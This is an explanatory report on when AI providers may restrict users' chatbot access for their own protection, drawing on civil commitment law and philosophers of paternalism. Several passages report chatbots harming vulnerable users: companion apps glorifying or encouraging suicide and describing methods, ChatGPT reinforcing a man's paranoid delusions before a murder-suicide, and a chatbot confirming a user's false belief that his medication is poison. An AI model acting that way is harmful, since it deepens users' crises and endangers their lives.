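# When AI Providers May Restrict a User's Access for the User's Own Protection

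## What it means to restrict a user for the user's own protection

Providers, the companies that run AI chatbots and control who may use them, sometimes interrupt, limit or end a person's use because they think it endangers that person. A protective restriction is a limit on someone's access that serves mainly that person's own safety. It is a form of paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices, without consent, for that person's own good. Medicine and law have long had rules about when anyone may do this to an adult, but the AI industry has few shared ones. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes AI laboratories working out their responses to suicidal users largely in isolation, because legal caution and competition limit what they tell one another.

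Suppose a man writes to a chatbot that he wants to die. The chatbot replies with the number of a crisis line. He says he would rather keep talking, and he talks about his divorce for an hour and a half. Then he writes again that he wants to die. The company's software has flagged both messages, but nobody there has read the conversation, so someone must have decided beforehand whether he gets another reply.

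Most current chatbots would go on talking to him. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help. The chatbots suggested outside help in every conversation, nearly always in the first reply. After the first refusal, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the subject almost at once, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept returning to it through nearly all ten refusals. Apart from the three most persistent chatbots, each one offered to continue the conversation in 82.5% to 100% of its replies after the first refusal. The researchers reached the models through a developer interface, without the instructions and filters that consumer apps may add, so the man in the example might get different replies.

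Whether continuing a conversation is good for a user in suicidal crisis depends partly on the chatbot. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) simulated 960 conversations between people in suicidal crisis and deployed products, and used a language model to count harmful behaviours in the replies. The companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, averaged 15.1 per conversation, compared with 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5. When the simulated user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, the companion apps' replies more often glorified suicide, encouraged it or described methods. Stopping that kind of conversation seems sensible.

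Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off a conversation when a user confides suicidal thoughts may amount to abandoning the person, and so may itself be a harm. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* that Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. For a user like her, the danger is visible only in the chat log.

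### From a crisis message to a closed account

Providers have options between continuing a conversation unchanged and ending it. One mild option is to show a message with a crisis line. Under Anthropic's protocol for its chatbot Claude, a banner with helpline details appears when software detects that a user may be expressing suicidal thoughts, and the conversation continues. Another is a break reminder, which the user can dismiss with one click. The one OpenAI showed in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) asks whether this is a good time for a break and has a button marked "Keep chatting". Strictly, neither measure restricts access, but both are included here because a provider that has not tried them will struggle to defend anything stronger.

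A topic limit blocks one subject and leaves the rest open. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to withhold instructions for self-harm while still responding with support, according to *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Other topic limits are much broader. Saltz and Leibowicz report that under Google's policy for Gemini in February 2026, when the system flags a message as a probable sign of suicide, it shows crisis resources and does not continue the conversation. This is hard for the user to distinguish from losing access.

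The provider can also switch the user to a different model. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch is temporary and happens message by message. He also said ChatGPT will name the active model when asked, but a user who doesn't ask may not know that the model has changed.

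Removing memory or companion features is a more severe restriction. A companion chatbot typically has a name, a personality and a store of what the user has told it, and a provider can remove these one at a time. OpenAI already lets parents switch off memory on a teenager's account. The *Addictive Design Act Section by Section*, a bill summary from the office of US Representative Balint, lists avatars, the use of personal information from earlier conversations, and conversations of more than two hours as separate design features. The order from mild to severe is only rough, because someone who has talked to the same character every night for two years might well prefer a locked account for one evening to a character that no longer remembers their conversations.

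The last three measures stop the use itself:

- A *pause* is a short stop in the chatbot's replies, after which use can resume. The PAUSE Act, a California bill that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in *AB 1988* (2026), would require one after a second crisis statement within 72 hours.
- A *suspension* is the loss of the account for a set period or until a review is finished.
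- A *termination* is permanent.

How much a termination restricts a user depends on how the provider enforces it. If the provider only deletes a login, the user can soon return under another email address. When OpenAI bans someone for violence, it may also ban that person's other accounts and try to detect new ones, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). A terminated user may also lose saved work and chat history, which matters a lot to someone who also uses the service for a job.

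A condition on access is something the user must accept or do to keep or regain access, such as naming a contact, proving their age, agreeing to a time limit, or talking to a clinician first. It can accompany any of the measures above, but it differs from them because the provider leaves the choice with the user and changes the consequences. How free that choice is depends on what the user would lose by refusing. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an OpenAI feature that lets adults nominate someone the company may alert in a crisis. The feature is optional, so it is not a condition, but it would become one if the man in the example had to name his sister before receiving another reply.

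### Protecting the user, protecting others, enforcing rules

A closed account looks the same from outside whatever the reason for closing it, but OpenAI's public statements keep the reasons fairly distinct. In August 2025 it said that conversations in which users plan to harm others go to human reviewers, who can ban accounts and may refer imminent threats to the police. Users who talked about harming themselves got supportive replies and crisis lines, and the company was not referring them to the police. Its April 2026 statement makes the same distinction, with bans that can be appealed for people who use the service to plan violence and de-escalation for people in distress.

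Legislators sometimes treat a user's risk to themselves and their risk to others as the same problem. The *Senior Chatbot Protection Act* (2026) from the Office of Senator Kelly has a single definition of "crisis" that covers both suicidal thoughts and an intent to harm others. This is partly reasonable, because one person can pose both risks. *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (Axios, 2025) mentions a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions. But a provider that doesn't distinguish between the two risks will apply the wrong standard to some users.

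Restricting a user's access is easiest to defend when it protects other people. No user is entitled to help with hurting someone else, and the person at risk never agreed to the risk. This defense hardly depends on whether the user is thinking clearly.

Rule enforcement concerns past conduct. A reviewer has to establish whether the user broke the terms he accepted. Those terms should have been clear, and the penalty should fit the breach. The company doesn't also have to show that the ban benefits anyone.

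A provider that restricts a user for his own protection has more to justify than one that acts to protect other people. It is relying on a prediction about him, and it must explain why an adult's own choice does not settle the matter. The restriction must also leave him better off. A ban on someone planning an attack can succeed even if it makes him miserable, but a ban that leaves a suicidal man more alone has failed at its only purpose. How the provider classifies its decision therefore matters. If it records the suicidal man's case as a breach of its self-harm policy, any appeal will consider only whether he wrote the words, which he did, and not whether the ban helped him.

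A provider may restrict a user because it fears a lawsuit, but say it is protecting the user because that sounds better. Other limits have different purposes. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) explains that Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end abusive conversations mainly out of concern for the model's possible welfare. Anthropic directs Claude not to use this ability when a user might be at imminent risk of self-harm.

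### Civil commitment as a source of standards

Civil commitment is legally authorised psychiatric detention or treatment outside the criminal law. The rules vary between countries and between US states. In the United States, a police officer or clinician typically brings in someone who seems to be in immediate danger, and a hospital may hold that person briefly, often for up to 72 hours, before a judge is involved. To keep the person longer, the hospital must prove in court that they have a mental disorder and either are a danger to themselves or others or, in many states, cannot meet their basic needs. The patient has a lawyer and a hearing. The order expires unless the hospital proves its case again.

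Involuntary commitment law is the most developed body of law on overriding people for their own good. Much of it dates from the 1960s and 1970s, when courts and legislatures reacted against hospitals that had kept people for years on a doctor's word. They had to decide how likely and how soon the harm must be, what counts as proof, who decides, and how long the decision lasts. AI providers must answer the same questions when they write rules for restricting users for their own protection.

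This report uses several terms from this law. The *dangerousness criterion* is the rule that the state may intervene only if a person is likely to harm themselves or others. *Decision-making capacity* is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information needed for a decision, and to communicate a choice. It applies to a particular decision at a particular time, so the man might have it in the afternoon and lack it that night after drinking heavily. In philosophy, *soft paternalism* is the view that only choices that are not sufficiently voluntary may be interfered with, while *hard paternalism* also permits interference with voluntary choices. *Least restrictive means* is the rule that no measure may be used if a milder one would give the same protection. A provider following it could not suspend the man's account if switching him to a more careful model would keep him as safe.

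A *review* is a check that the decision-maker must carry out without being asked, while an *appeal* is a challenge that the affected person brings. Review is more important in a crisis because someone in despair is unlikely to file an appeal.

The comparison with involuntary commitment is imperfect. Being detained in a locked ward is a far greater loss than losing a chatbot account, but a hospital that detains a patient takes on a duty to care for them, while a provider that closes an account usually does nothing further. One problem with commitment applies fairly directly to account restrictions. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines or hide suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. Users who learn that a second message will get no reply may likewise not send one.

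### State power and private refusal of service

Commitment law restrains governments. The US Constitution forbids the federal and state governments to take away a person's liberty without due process of law, and courts have based the hearings and standards of proof in commitment cases on that requirement. It generally doesn't apply to private companies. A provider may usually refuse service under its terms if it complies with contract, consumer and anti-discrimination law. It could close the man's account without a hearing, and he would probably have little basis to sue.

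For a provider, the tests of commitment law serve as ethical standards, not binding law. The argument for borrowing them is that they guard against dangers that exist whoever holds the power. Like a hospital, a provider judges someone who may disagree, relies on incomplete evidence, and has its own interests in the result. The argument against is that a patient cannot leave a ward, whereas a user can open a competing chatbot in under a minute. A company may also reasonably decline to continue a conversation it believes is hurting someone. These are good reasons to ask less of a provider than of a state, but they do not show that it owes the user nothing, particularly when the nearest substitute is a companion app of the sort Liao and colleagues found most harmful.

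Accepting a provider's terms is weak consent to something as serious as losing help in a crisis, though a provider might argue that it is enough. Senator Kelly's bill defines consent more strictly for the practices it covers. The option to refuse must be at least as prominent as the option to agree, and continued use of the chatbot does not count as agreement.

When a legislature orders the restriction, the company still carries it out, but the statute can be challenged on constitutional grounds because the order comes from the state.

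### One person or a whole class

The discussion of the man so far concerns a judgment about one person, but many existing limits require no such judgment. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be 18 or older. A California law of September 2026 imposes time limits on minors' use of chatbots, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. The law applies to a seventeen-year-old doing homework as well as to one in crisis. A class rule like this is attractive because it is predictable, legislators can debate it in public, and nobody has to assess an individual's state of mind.

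Restricting a class of users can also burden people outside it. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would bar minors from companion platforms and would not accept a self-reported birth date as proof of age, according to Tech Policy Press' *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*. Omary and Huddleston (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, point out that every American, including adults, would have to verify their age before using a generative AI chatbot.

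Rules that restrict a whole class of users are harder to justify when its members are adults. The law presumes that an adult has capacity until someone shows otherwise, and most people over seventy, or with a diagnosis of depression, can decide for themselves whether to talk to a chatbot. But to judge each person individually, the provider needs evidence about each one, and so has to monitor what they write. Some risk becomes clear only over time, from subtle signals in scattered messages, and OpenAI calls recognising it a difficult, long-term challenge.

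A fixed trigger, such as a pause for anyone who mentions suicide twice in an evening, falls somewhere between a general rule and a judgment about a particular user. It treats everyone who writes the words the same way, including novelists and people quoting a song. It becomes a judgment about the particular user only when a human reviewer reads the conversation.

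## Philosophical arguments about protecting people from themselves

Much of the philosophical debate about protecting adults from themselves responds to the Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill (1859) argued in *On Liberty* that society may use force or social pressure against someone only to prevent harm to others, a rule known as the harm principle. He wrote that a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." In Mill's view, others may argue with, persuade or beg the person, but may not compel them or punish them for going ahead.

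Mill meant his harm principle to cover what people do "individually or collectively", so a company is not exempt just because it is private. A provider that followed the principle could show a suicidal user a helpline and urge him to call it, but it would struggle to justify locking a clear-thinking adult out of his account for his own sake.

### The unsafe bridge

The last chapter of *On Liberty* describes a man about to step onto a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe, with no time to warn him. Mill thinks the official or any passer-by may grab the man and turn him back. This doesn't really infringe his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and "he does not desire to fall into the river".

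Mill's bridge example depends on the danger being certain. If there is only a risk, Mill says, the man alone can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough, and others may warn him but not forcibly stop him. He makes an exception for children, for people who are delirious, and for people too excited or absorbed to think properly. A provider is rarely certain that a conversation will end in harm, so it would usually have to rely on that exception. The exception might well cover a man who has written twice in one evening that he wants to die.

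Later philosophers have used the bridge to argue for stopping someone in order to find out what he knows. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, Gerald Dworkin imagines that the man speaks only Japanese and nobody can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist would hold him back until it was clear whether he knew the bridge was dangerous. If he knew and still wanted to cross, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist would have to let him cross.

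A short stop like this is much easier to justify than a lasting ban. The official stops the man to learn a fact about him, then lets him make the decision himself. If the official has misjudged him, the man loses a few minutes. Whoever imposes a ban assumes that the man will still be ignorant or confused next month, about decisions he hasn't yet faced, and one bad evening is poor evidence for that.

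This argument supports a pause only if the provider uses it to inform the user or to learn about his situation. If a chatbot goes silent for twenty minutes and then resumes, neither the user nor the company has learned anything, though the user's mood may have passed. The chatbot could instead ask whether he is alone, whether he has been drinking, and whether he has the means to kill himself nearby. The official who grabs the man also takes him off the bridge, while a provider that stops replying leaves the user where he was.

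### Feinberg's sliding scale

In *Harm to Self*, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1986) develops Mill's exception into a defense of soft paternalism. He argues that the state may stop someone from harming himself if the choice isn't voluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. Ignorance, coercion, drugs and mental illness can all make a choice nonvoluntary. In one of his examples, a normally calm man who has been experimenting with hard drugs falls into a sudden frenzy and seizes a butcher's knife to cut his own throat. Feinberg thinks stopping him doesn't override his will, because the frenzy doesn't reflect his will. A hard paternalist might stop him even if he were sober and had thought about it for a year.

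Almost nobody decides with complete information and perfect calm, so Feinberg asks whether a choice is voluntary *enough*. The standard rises as the possible harm becomes larger, more likely, or harder to undo. If someone is about to spread cherry jam on his toast thinking it is strawberry, others may tell him, but they shouldn't physically stop him. But if he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, they must stop him and check that he knows what it is.

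Decisions that risk death always face a demanding test, because nobody can correct a fatal mistake. Feinberg would relax it somewhat for an old patient in terrible pain from an incurable illness, for whom death may be a smaller harm. He would not make the test harder for a foolish choice unless the choice was so bizarre that it suggested the person was not thinking rationally at all.

When the man writes that he wants to die, the possible harm is the worst and most permanent there is. The scale therefore requires strong evidence that he is thinking clearly, and if he has been drinking all evening, there is probably little. Feinberg thinks the size of the harm justifies checking whether the choice is voluntary. He does not assume that suicidal people can't choose freely, because he thinks their reasons vary too much for the intention alone to be reliable evidence either way.

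Feinberg doesn't think depression settles whether someone can decide rationally either. He discusses a play, *Whose Life Is It Anyway?*, in which a sculptor paralysed from the neck down asks to leave hospital and die. The sculptor's doctor argues that wanting to die shows that he can't decide rationally. Feinberg objects that this is circular, since no request to die could ever count as rational by that standard. He would ask instead whether the man understands his situation, reasons coherently and stays consistent, which resembles what courts ask about decision-making capacity. A provider would repeat the doctor's mistake if it treated the word "suicide" in a message as proof that the user couldn't decide rationally.

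Feinberg's theory easily justifies keeping the man from killing himself that night. It less clearly justifies ending his conversation with the chatbot, because talking is not the fatal act. If the chatbot is describing methods, stopping those descriptions makes him safer, but if the conversation is keeping him from acting, the theory gives no reason to end it.

Suppose a user becomes wrongly convinced, over weeks of conversation with a chatbot, that his medication is poison. Feinberg thinks such a factual mistake can make a choice nonvoluntary. An inventor who jumps off a tall building wearing iron wings believes he will fly, so he hasn't chosen to fall. Feinberg would hold him back even if he had heard the warnings and rejected them.

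But Feinberg would let another inventor jump because nobody knows what will happen. This inventor is a scientist who has tested his wings for ten years, though most experts doubted his data. Providers will meet both kinds of case. A company can be confident that a man should not stop taking insulin because a chatbot agreed it was poisoned, but much less confident that his accusations against his employer are false.

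Even a nonvoluntary choice deserves protection if it isn't dangerous. Feinberg points out that a drunk should be free to walk home along a safe road. Similarly, a user can spend years on a false theory of gravity without giving anyone a reason to restrict him. If his belief becomes dangerous, a pause to check his understanding will achieve little, because he will say he understands perfectly. Stopping the chatbot from agreeing with him, perhaps by switching him to a more careful model, would help more.

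**Heavy companion use.** A woman who spends five hours every evening with an AI companion risks a harm that is slow, uncertain and mostly reversible. On Feinberg's scale, her choice doesn't need to be especially voluntary to be respected. If she knows that she is seeing less of her friends and prefers it that way, he would not interfere.

It is less clear whether she does know the risks. Feinberg says that someone who takes a drug without realising it is addictive has not really chosen the risk, and that a person can be dimly aware of a risk without fully appreciating it. A companion differs from an addictive drug, but a user who has no idea that the designers made it hard to leave has also chosen her five hours less freely than it seems. The provider can give her that information. Mill similarly thought the law could require sellers to label poisons, since no buyer could wish not to know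 the danger. A daily limit that she sets for herself would also fit Feinberg's theory. If she understands the risks and the company still imposes a limit for her own good, only hard paternalism can justify it.

### Overriding a choice that is clearly voluntary

In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, the philosopher Richard Arneson disagrees with where Feinberg draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable paternalism. He doubts that a nonvoluntary choice is as foreign to the person as Feinberg claims, because someone's settled character may include a taste for impetuous decisions. His main argument is that every right protects some interest, and an infringement may damage that interest badly or hardly at all. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates nearly every serious decision are both paternalistic, but the seat-belt law takes away very little self-determination.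 When the good at stake for the person is enormous and the loss of control is slight, Arneson thinks interference can be right even against a voluntary choice, and he calls an absolute ban on it fanaticism.

Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2012) draws on psychology to argue that people misjudge risks in predictable ways, and so often choose means that defeat their own goals. Conly thinks the state should sometimes remove the bad option, for example by banning cigarettes. Jason Hanna's *In Our Best Interest* (2018) defends paternalism more broadly, and treats the benefit to the person as a good reason to intervene even when the choice is voluntary.

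On these views, a provider could end companion sessions after three hours without asking whether the user understood the risks, but it would still have to show that the limit does her good. This is hard to show for more severe restrictions. A break reminder does almost no harm, so a small benefit is enough to justify it, but permanently losing an account may harm an isolated user a great deal.

Restricting an adult for her own good can insult her. Someone who overrides her decision about her own life puts his judgment above hers on a matter that is hers to decide. Philosophers who follow Kant object that this fails to respect her as a person who can reason, even if she is better off afterwards. Conly replies that everyone has weaknesses in judgment, including the people who write the rules, so admitting them insults nobody. This reply works well for seat belts and for a session limit that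 applies to every user, but not for a provider that tells one woman that she, unlike its other customers, can't handle the product.

A second objection, which Daniel Groll made in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012), is that a competent person's will should decide such matters, and that treating her will as merely one consideration about her good is already paternalistic. A psychiatrist in the play about the sculptor behaves as Groll would want. He testifies that the sculptor is rational, even though he tells the lawyer he doesn't think the sculptor has made the right decision.

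One reply is that people can be wrong by their own standards. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes interventions that correct a person by her own standards, including those of her "true" or "ideal" self, from interventions that apply an outside standard. A man who has said for years that he wants to see his daughter grow up may be going against his own values when he wants to die tonight. If a provider removes a widow's AI companion because it thinks people ought to have human friends, it is imposing values that may not be hers. But a provider has to infer a user's deeper values from his chats, and anyone looking for a reason to restrict him could probably find an old message to support it.

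Mill thought the strongest argument against interfering with purely personal conduct was that outsiders know too little. When the public does interfere, he wrote, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". Dworkin answered in *Paternalism* that an argument from consequences can give only a presumption against interfering, not an absolute ban, because outsiders do sometimes know better.

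An AI provider can compare one conversation with millions of others, and it may be the only party to have heard about a user's suicidal thoughts, as in the case of Sophie Rottenberg. But it can't tell whether the user's sister is in the next room, or whether the user is writing a novel. What it knows is useful for identifying a feature that harms many users and changing it for everyone, but much less useful for deciding that a particular person would be better off without an account.

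### Letting an earlier self decide

These objections are much weaker if the user asked for the restriction. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them not to release him, whatever he orders later. When he begs to be freed, they keep him tied. This arrangement is called a Ulysses contract, after his Latin name. Psychiatric advance directives use the same idea, and researchers have run trials to test whether they reduce compulsory treatment.

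A chatbot user could easily make such a contract. On a good day, he might tell the provider to stop open-ended conversation after midnight if he mentions suicide, to message his sister, and to ignore him if he tries to switch the setting off. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) distinguish guidance that a user has authorised, so that his immediate actions better fit his deeper goals, from goals that a system imposes on him. The contract is authorised guidance on the day he signs it, but it is harder to classify when he says at one in the morning that he has changed his mind.

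Feinberg argues that the more voluntary of the two requests should prevail. A friend who has promised to wake someone at five should ignore his sleepy protests, and a host who has promised to serve a guest only two drinks should refuse the third. Sometimes the earlier request is the less voluntary one, for example if the person made it during a deep but temporary depression, and then the later, calmer request should prevail.

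The difficult case is a person who thinks clearly both when he binds himself and when he asks to be released. Feinberg uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he begs her. Years later, he has become a conservative and begs her to revoke it. Feinberg thinks the promise still binds her, because the young man was the same person and had foreseen exactly this change, but that she might still be right to break it out of pity if keeping it would make her husband permanently miserable.

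That seems too strict for a chatbot account. The Russian knew what he might become and rejected it, but a user who sets up a midnight lock can't foresee everything that might make it a bad idea. His sister may turn out to be part of the problem. He may find that the lock makes the nights worse, or start therapy with someone who wants him to use the chatbot after midnight. These are good reasons to drop the lock, not the weakness he was guarding against. If the provider holds him to the old instruction anyway, it is enforcing a plan he has sensibly given up. Mill set an outer limit on such agreements when he argued that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because he would give up all his future freedom in a single act.

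It also matters which mistake would be worse. Feinberg describes a farmer who broke his neck and, after six months in and out of intensive care, refused to go back on a ventilator. Three weeks later, short of oxygen and disoriented, he asked for one. His sons insisted the staff follow his earlier wish. A 1976 California law let patients revoke an instruction to withhold life support at any time, whatever their mental state. Feinberg agrees that a request to live needs less proof than a request to die, though he isn't sure the gap should be as wide as California made it.

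With a chatbot, it is often unclear which mistake is worse. A user who pleads to reopen the conversation at one in the morning could be like the farmer asking for air or like Odysseus asking to be untied. A provider should therefore honour such contracts only if they are short and narrow. The man should be able to cancel his by asking again the next afternoon, and it should expire after a few months unless he renews it. While the contract is in force, the provider could block the companion character he finds hard to leave and still give him something to talk to.

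### The provider's position

A doctor who overrides a patient has usually examined him and can lose a licence. A state acts under laws that voters can change and courts can review, whereas an AI provider relies on its terms of service. Dworkin counts interference by private institutions as paternalism, but that doesn't mean they have the authority to interfere.

The provider's interests make this worse. It has a reason to leave the woman with the AI companion alone, because it earns money from her use, at least if she pays by subscription. It also has a reason to cut off the suicidal man quickly, because it could be sued if he dies. In both cases, the opposite might be better for the user.

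Mill called alcohol sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness "a real evil" and thought it justified the state in restricting them and demanding guarantees. But he opposed limiting the number of pubs just to make drink harder to get, since this would inconvenience everyone because some people drink too much. Applied to AI, his argument supports outside checks on how providers treat vulnerable users, but gives little support to letting providers themselves decide when to cut a user off.

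The provider has a stronger claim to act if its product is helping to cause the harm. If a chatbot has spent weeks confirming a man's belief that his medication is poison, the company is closer to someone who told him an unsafe bridge was safe than to a bystander who sees him about to cross it. His consent to the conversation counts for little because it rests on false beliefs that the chatbot reinforced. Stopping the chatbot from misleading him is therefore partly a way for the company to avoid harming someone else, which Mill's principle plainly allows. But the company also has some duty to help repair a crisis it helped cause, and closing the account may be a way of avoiding that duty.

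### Whether withdrawal is only a refusal to take part

A provider might answer that it isn't interfering with anyone, because the chatbot belongs to the company and the company is only declining to take part in a conversation. This argument has some merit. Mill allowed people to avoid someone whose conduct they dislike, provided they don't set out to make that person's life worse. Feinberg considers the argument that one person's freedom to harm himself gives nobody else a right to profit from it. He doubts that a liberal could turn this into law, but an individual or a company could easily adopt it as a reason to stop selling.

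In his encyclopedia entry, Dworkin asks what counts as interference. He gives the example of a wife who hides her sleeping pills so that her suicidal husband can't take them. She acts for his good and without his consent, but the pills are hers, and Dworkin leaves open whether she has limited his liberty. A provider that withdraws its own chatbot to protect a user is in much the same position.

The answer depends partly on what the provider had already offered. A company that never sells romantic companions to anyone has stayed out of that business. But if a company sells them to everyone and then withdraws a widow's because it thinks she should meet real people, it has made a judgment about how she ought to live. She may have relied on the companion for two years and arranged her evenings around it, so it is hard to describe the withdrawal as merely declining to provide a service, even if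 she has no legal right to it.

The reason for refusing also matters. A company can honestly say that it doesn't want its product involved in a suicide, much as a barman can refuse to pour another drink because he wants no part in what happens next. This reason concerns the company's own conduct, so it doesn't require a theory of what is good for the customer.

A provider most clearly goes beyond refusing service when it sets a condition for the user's return. If it tells the man that he may come back once a clinician approves, it is using his wish to return as a way to change what he does about his health. Mill objected to a similar rule for poisons. He thought that requiring a medical certificate for every purchase would make poisons always expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses.

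## Legal tests for involuntary intervention: danger, incapacity and least restrictive means

Courts have faced the dispute about paternalism when deciding whether particular people could go home. American judges usually begin with the state's powers. Rogers (2023), in *Involuntary Civil Commitment*, a report for the US Congress, describes two that can justify confinement. Under the *police power*, a state protects public order and safety, so it may confine people who are a threat. Under *parens patriae*, Latin for "parent of the country", it cares for people who cannot care for themselves. This second power rests on the assumption that the person can't make an informed decision about treatment.

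Rogers places danger to oneself under the police power, alongside danger to others, but the fit is awkward because a person who threatens only their own life is hardly a threat to public order. If the state confines them for their own sake, it is acting to care for them, and it should then matter whether they can decide for themselves. Many US states nevertheless let a judge commit a suicidal person without separately finding that they lack capacity. An AI provider that restricts a suicidal user on evidence of danger alone also leaves open whether the user can decide for themselves.

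States once needed very little evidence of danger or incapacity to commit someone. In 1860, Elizabeth Packard's husband had her confined in an Illinois hospital under a law that let husbands commit their wives without real evidence of mental illness. After her release, she campaigned successfully for court procedures in four states. A century later, many states required evidence of mental illness and a need for treatment, but little more. Wisconsin's statute, for example, let a judge commit anyone who was mentally ill and "a proper subject for custody and treatment".

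### From need for treatment to danger

In September 1962, a policeman found sixty-year-old Catherine Lake wandering in Washington, D.C. She had a brain disease associated with ageing and sometimes couldn't say where she was. A court committed her to Saint Elizabeths, a public psychiatric hospital. A psychiatrist testified that she was no danger to others and would not hurt herself on purpose, but that she tended to wander off. She had once been missing for about 32 hours and had come back with a minor injury. The psychiatrist did not object to her living in a nursing home. The trial judge refused to release her, but said she could apply again if she showed that somewhere else would look after her.

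In *Lake v. Cameron* (1966), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted 5–4 to send Mrs Lake's case back to the trial court. Chief Judge Bazelon wrote that detaining ill people only because they endanger themselves "should not go beyond what is necessary for their protection". A new statute let judges order other kinds of treatment, so the trial court had to consider them. Bazelon suggested day care, foster care, visits from a nurse, welfare payments for private care, and an identity card so that police could take her home. Mrs Lake didn't have to find these alternatives herself, because the government had the means to look for them and she didn't.

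Warren Burger, later Chief Justice of the United States, dissented. He thought the majority was making a trial court do the work of a social agency, and pointed out that Mrs Lake had asked for release, not for a search for alternatives. He also suspected that few people would object if she received the same care in a geriatric home with a pleasant name.

The search did not help her, and she stayed at Saint Elizabeths. When the case returned to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Lake v. Cameron* (1967), the same trial judge found that she needed constant supervision, which ruled out the identity card and day care. The hospital's foster homes were unsuitable for someone who wandered, and public funds would not pay for a nursing home that could watch her closely enough. A duty to consider milder measures achieves little if nobody has provided any, and an AI company that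 has built only a warning banner and a ban would have nothing in between to consider.

Alberta Lessard's case changed both the grounds for commitment and the search for alternatives to it. In October 1971, two police officers picked her up outside her home in West Allis, Wisconsin, after an alleged suicide attempt. A judge extended her detention several times without telling her. When she had a hearing, a hospital psychiatrist testified that she had no present suicidal tendencies, and she offered to accept outpatient treatment. The judge committed her for another thirty days and gave no reason except that she was mentally ill. The hospital sent her home three days later, but the court renewed the order every month.

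*Lessard v. Schmidt* (1972) was a class action on behalf of all adults held under Wisconsin's commitment law. The federal District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin held that the state must prove an "extreme likelihood" that the person will do immediate harm to themselves or others. The proof had to include a recent act, attempt or threat to do substantial harm. A patient with a bad heart may refuse to go to hospital, and the judges thought a mentally ill patient should have the same choice unless the state proves that the illness leaves her unable to make it. They also required anyone who recommends full-time hospitalisation to show which alternatives exist, which ones that person investigated, and why those were unsuitable.

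In its summary of *Lessard v. Schmidt*, the Treatment Advocacy Center, which favours wider commitment laws, calls the decision the high-water mark of restrictions on commitment. The Supreme Court twice set the judgment aside, and the district court twice reinstated most of it, replacing "extreme" likelihood with "imminent". Many states narrowed their commitment laws, though most did not adopt every protection in the ruling. The Center objects that the judges considered only the liberty that a hospital takes away, and ignored the possibility that illness had already taken some of it and that treatment might restore it. Feinberg's account of nonvoluntary choices supports this objection, but it fits Lessard herself poorly, since she had offered to accept treatment.

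A judge committed Kenneth Donaldson to a Florida state hospital in 1957 with a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia, after his father started the proceedings. He spent nearly fifteen years there, but nobody produced evidence that he was suicidal or had done anything dangerous. He had supported himself for about fourteen years before his commitment, and he found a responsible job in hotel administration immediately after his release. A halfway house and an old college friend had offered to look after him, but the superintendent, J. B. O'Connor, said he would release Donaldson only to his parents, though he knew they were too old and frail to take him. O'Connor called Donaldson's treatment "milieu therapy", which hospital staff admitted meant keeping him in the hospital.

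In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may not confine, "without more", a person who is not dangerous and can live safely in freedom, alone or with help from willing family or friends. Even if the state had good reason to confine Donaldson in 1957, it had to release him once that reason no longer applied.

This holding is narrower than many summaries suggest. The Court declined to decide whether a state may confine a harmless person to treat him, because Donaldson had received no treatment. *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* (2026), an article in a journal of psychiatry and law, nevertheless describes the Court as requiring both mental illness and dangerousness. Johnston (2025), in *The Constitutionality of Assisted Outpatient Treatment*, reads later Supreme Court decisions as suggesting that a state may not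 confine a harmless person for treatment, but notes that the Court has never expressly said so.

Burger, by then Chief Justice, agreed with the result but thought a legislature could still choose to shelter people who would come to real harm outside, even if no treatment worked. He also cautioned that different protective powers may rest on different reasons, and that the reasons for one cannot be used to justify another. By the same reasoning, evidence that justifies showing a user a helpline doesn't automatically justify closing his account.

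### What counts as danger

Courts rarely define "dangerous" exactly, but according to Johnston some of them consider separately how serious the harm would be, how likely it is and how soon it would come. A court can accept less of one factor if there is more of another. Severity matters most. In 1980, Massachusetts's highest court accepted that harm nearly as serious as death need not be quite so imminent. But even harm that is certain to occur may be too slight to justify confinement.

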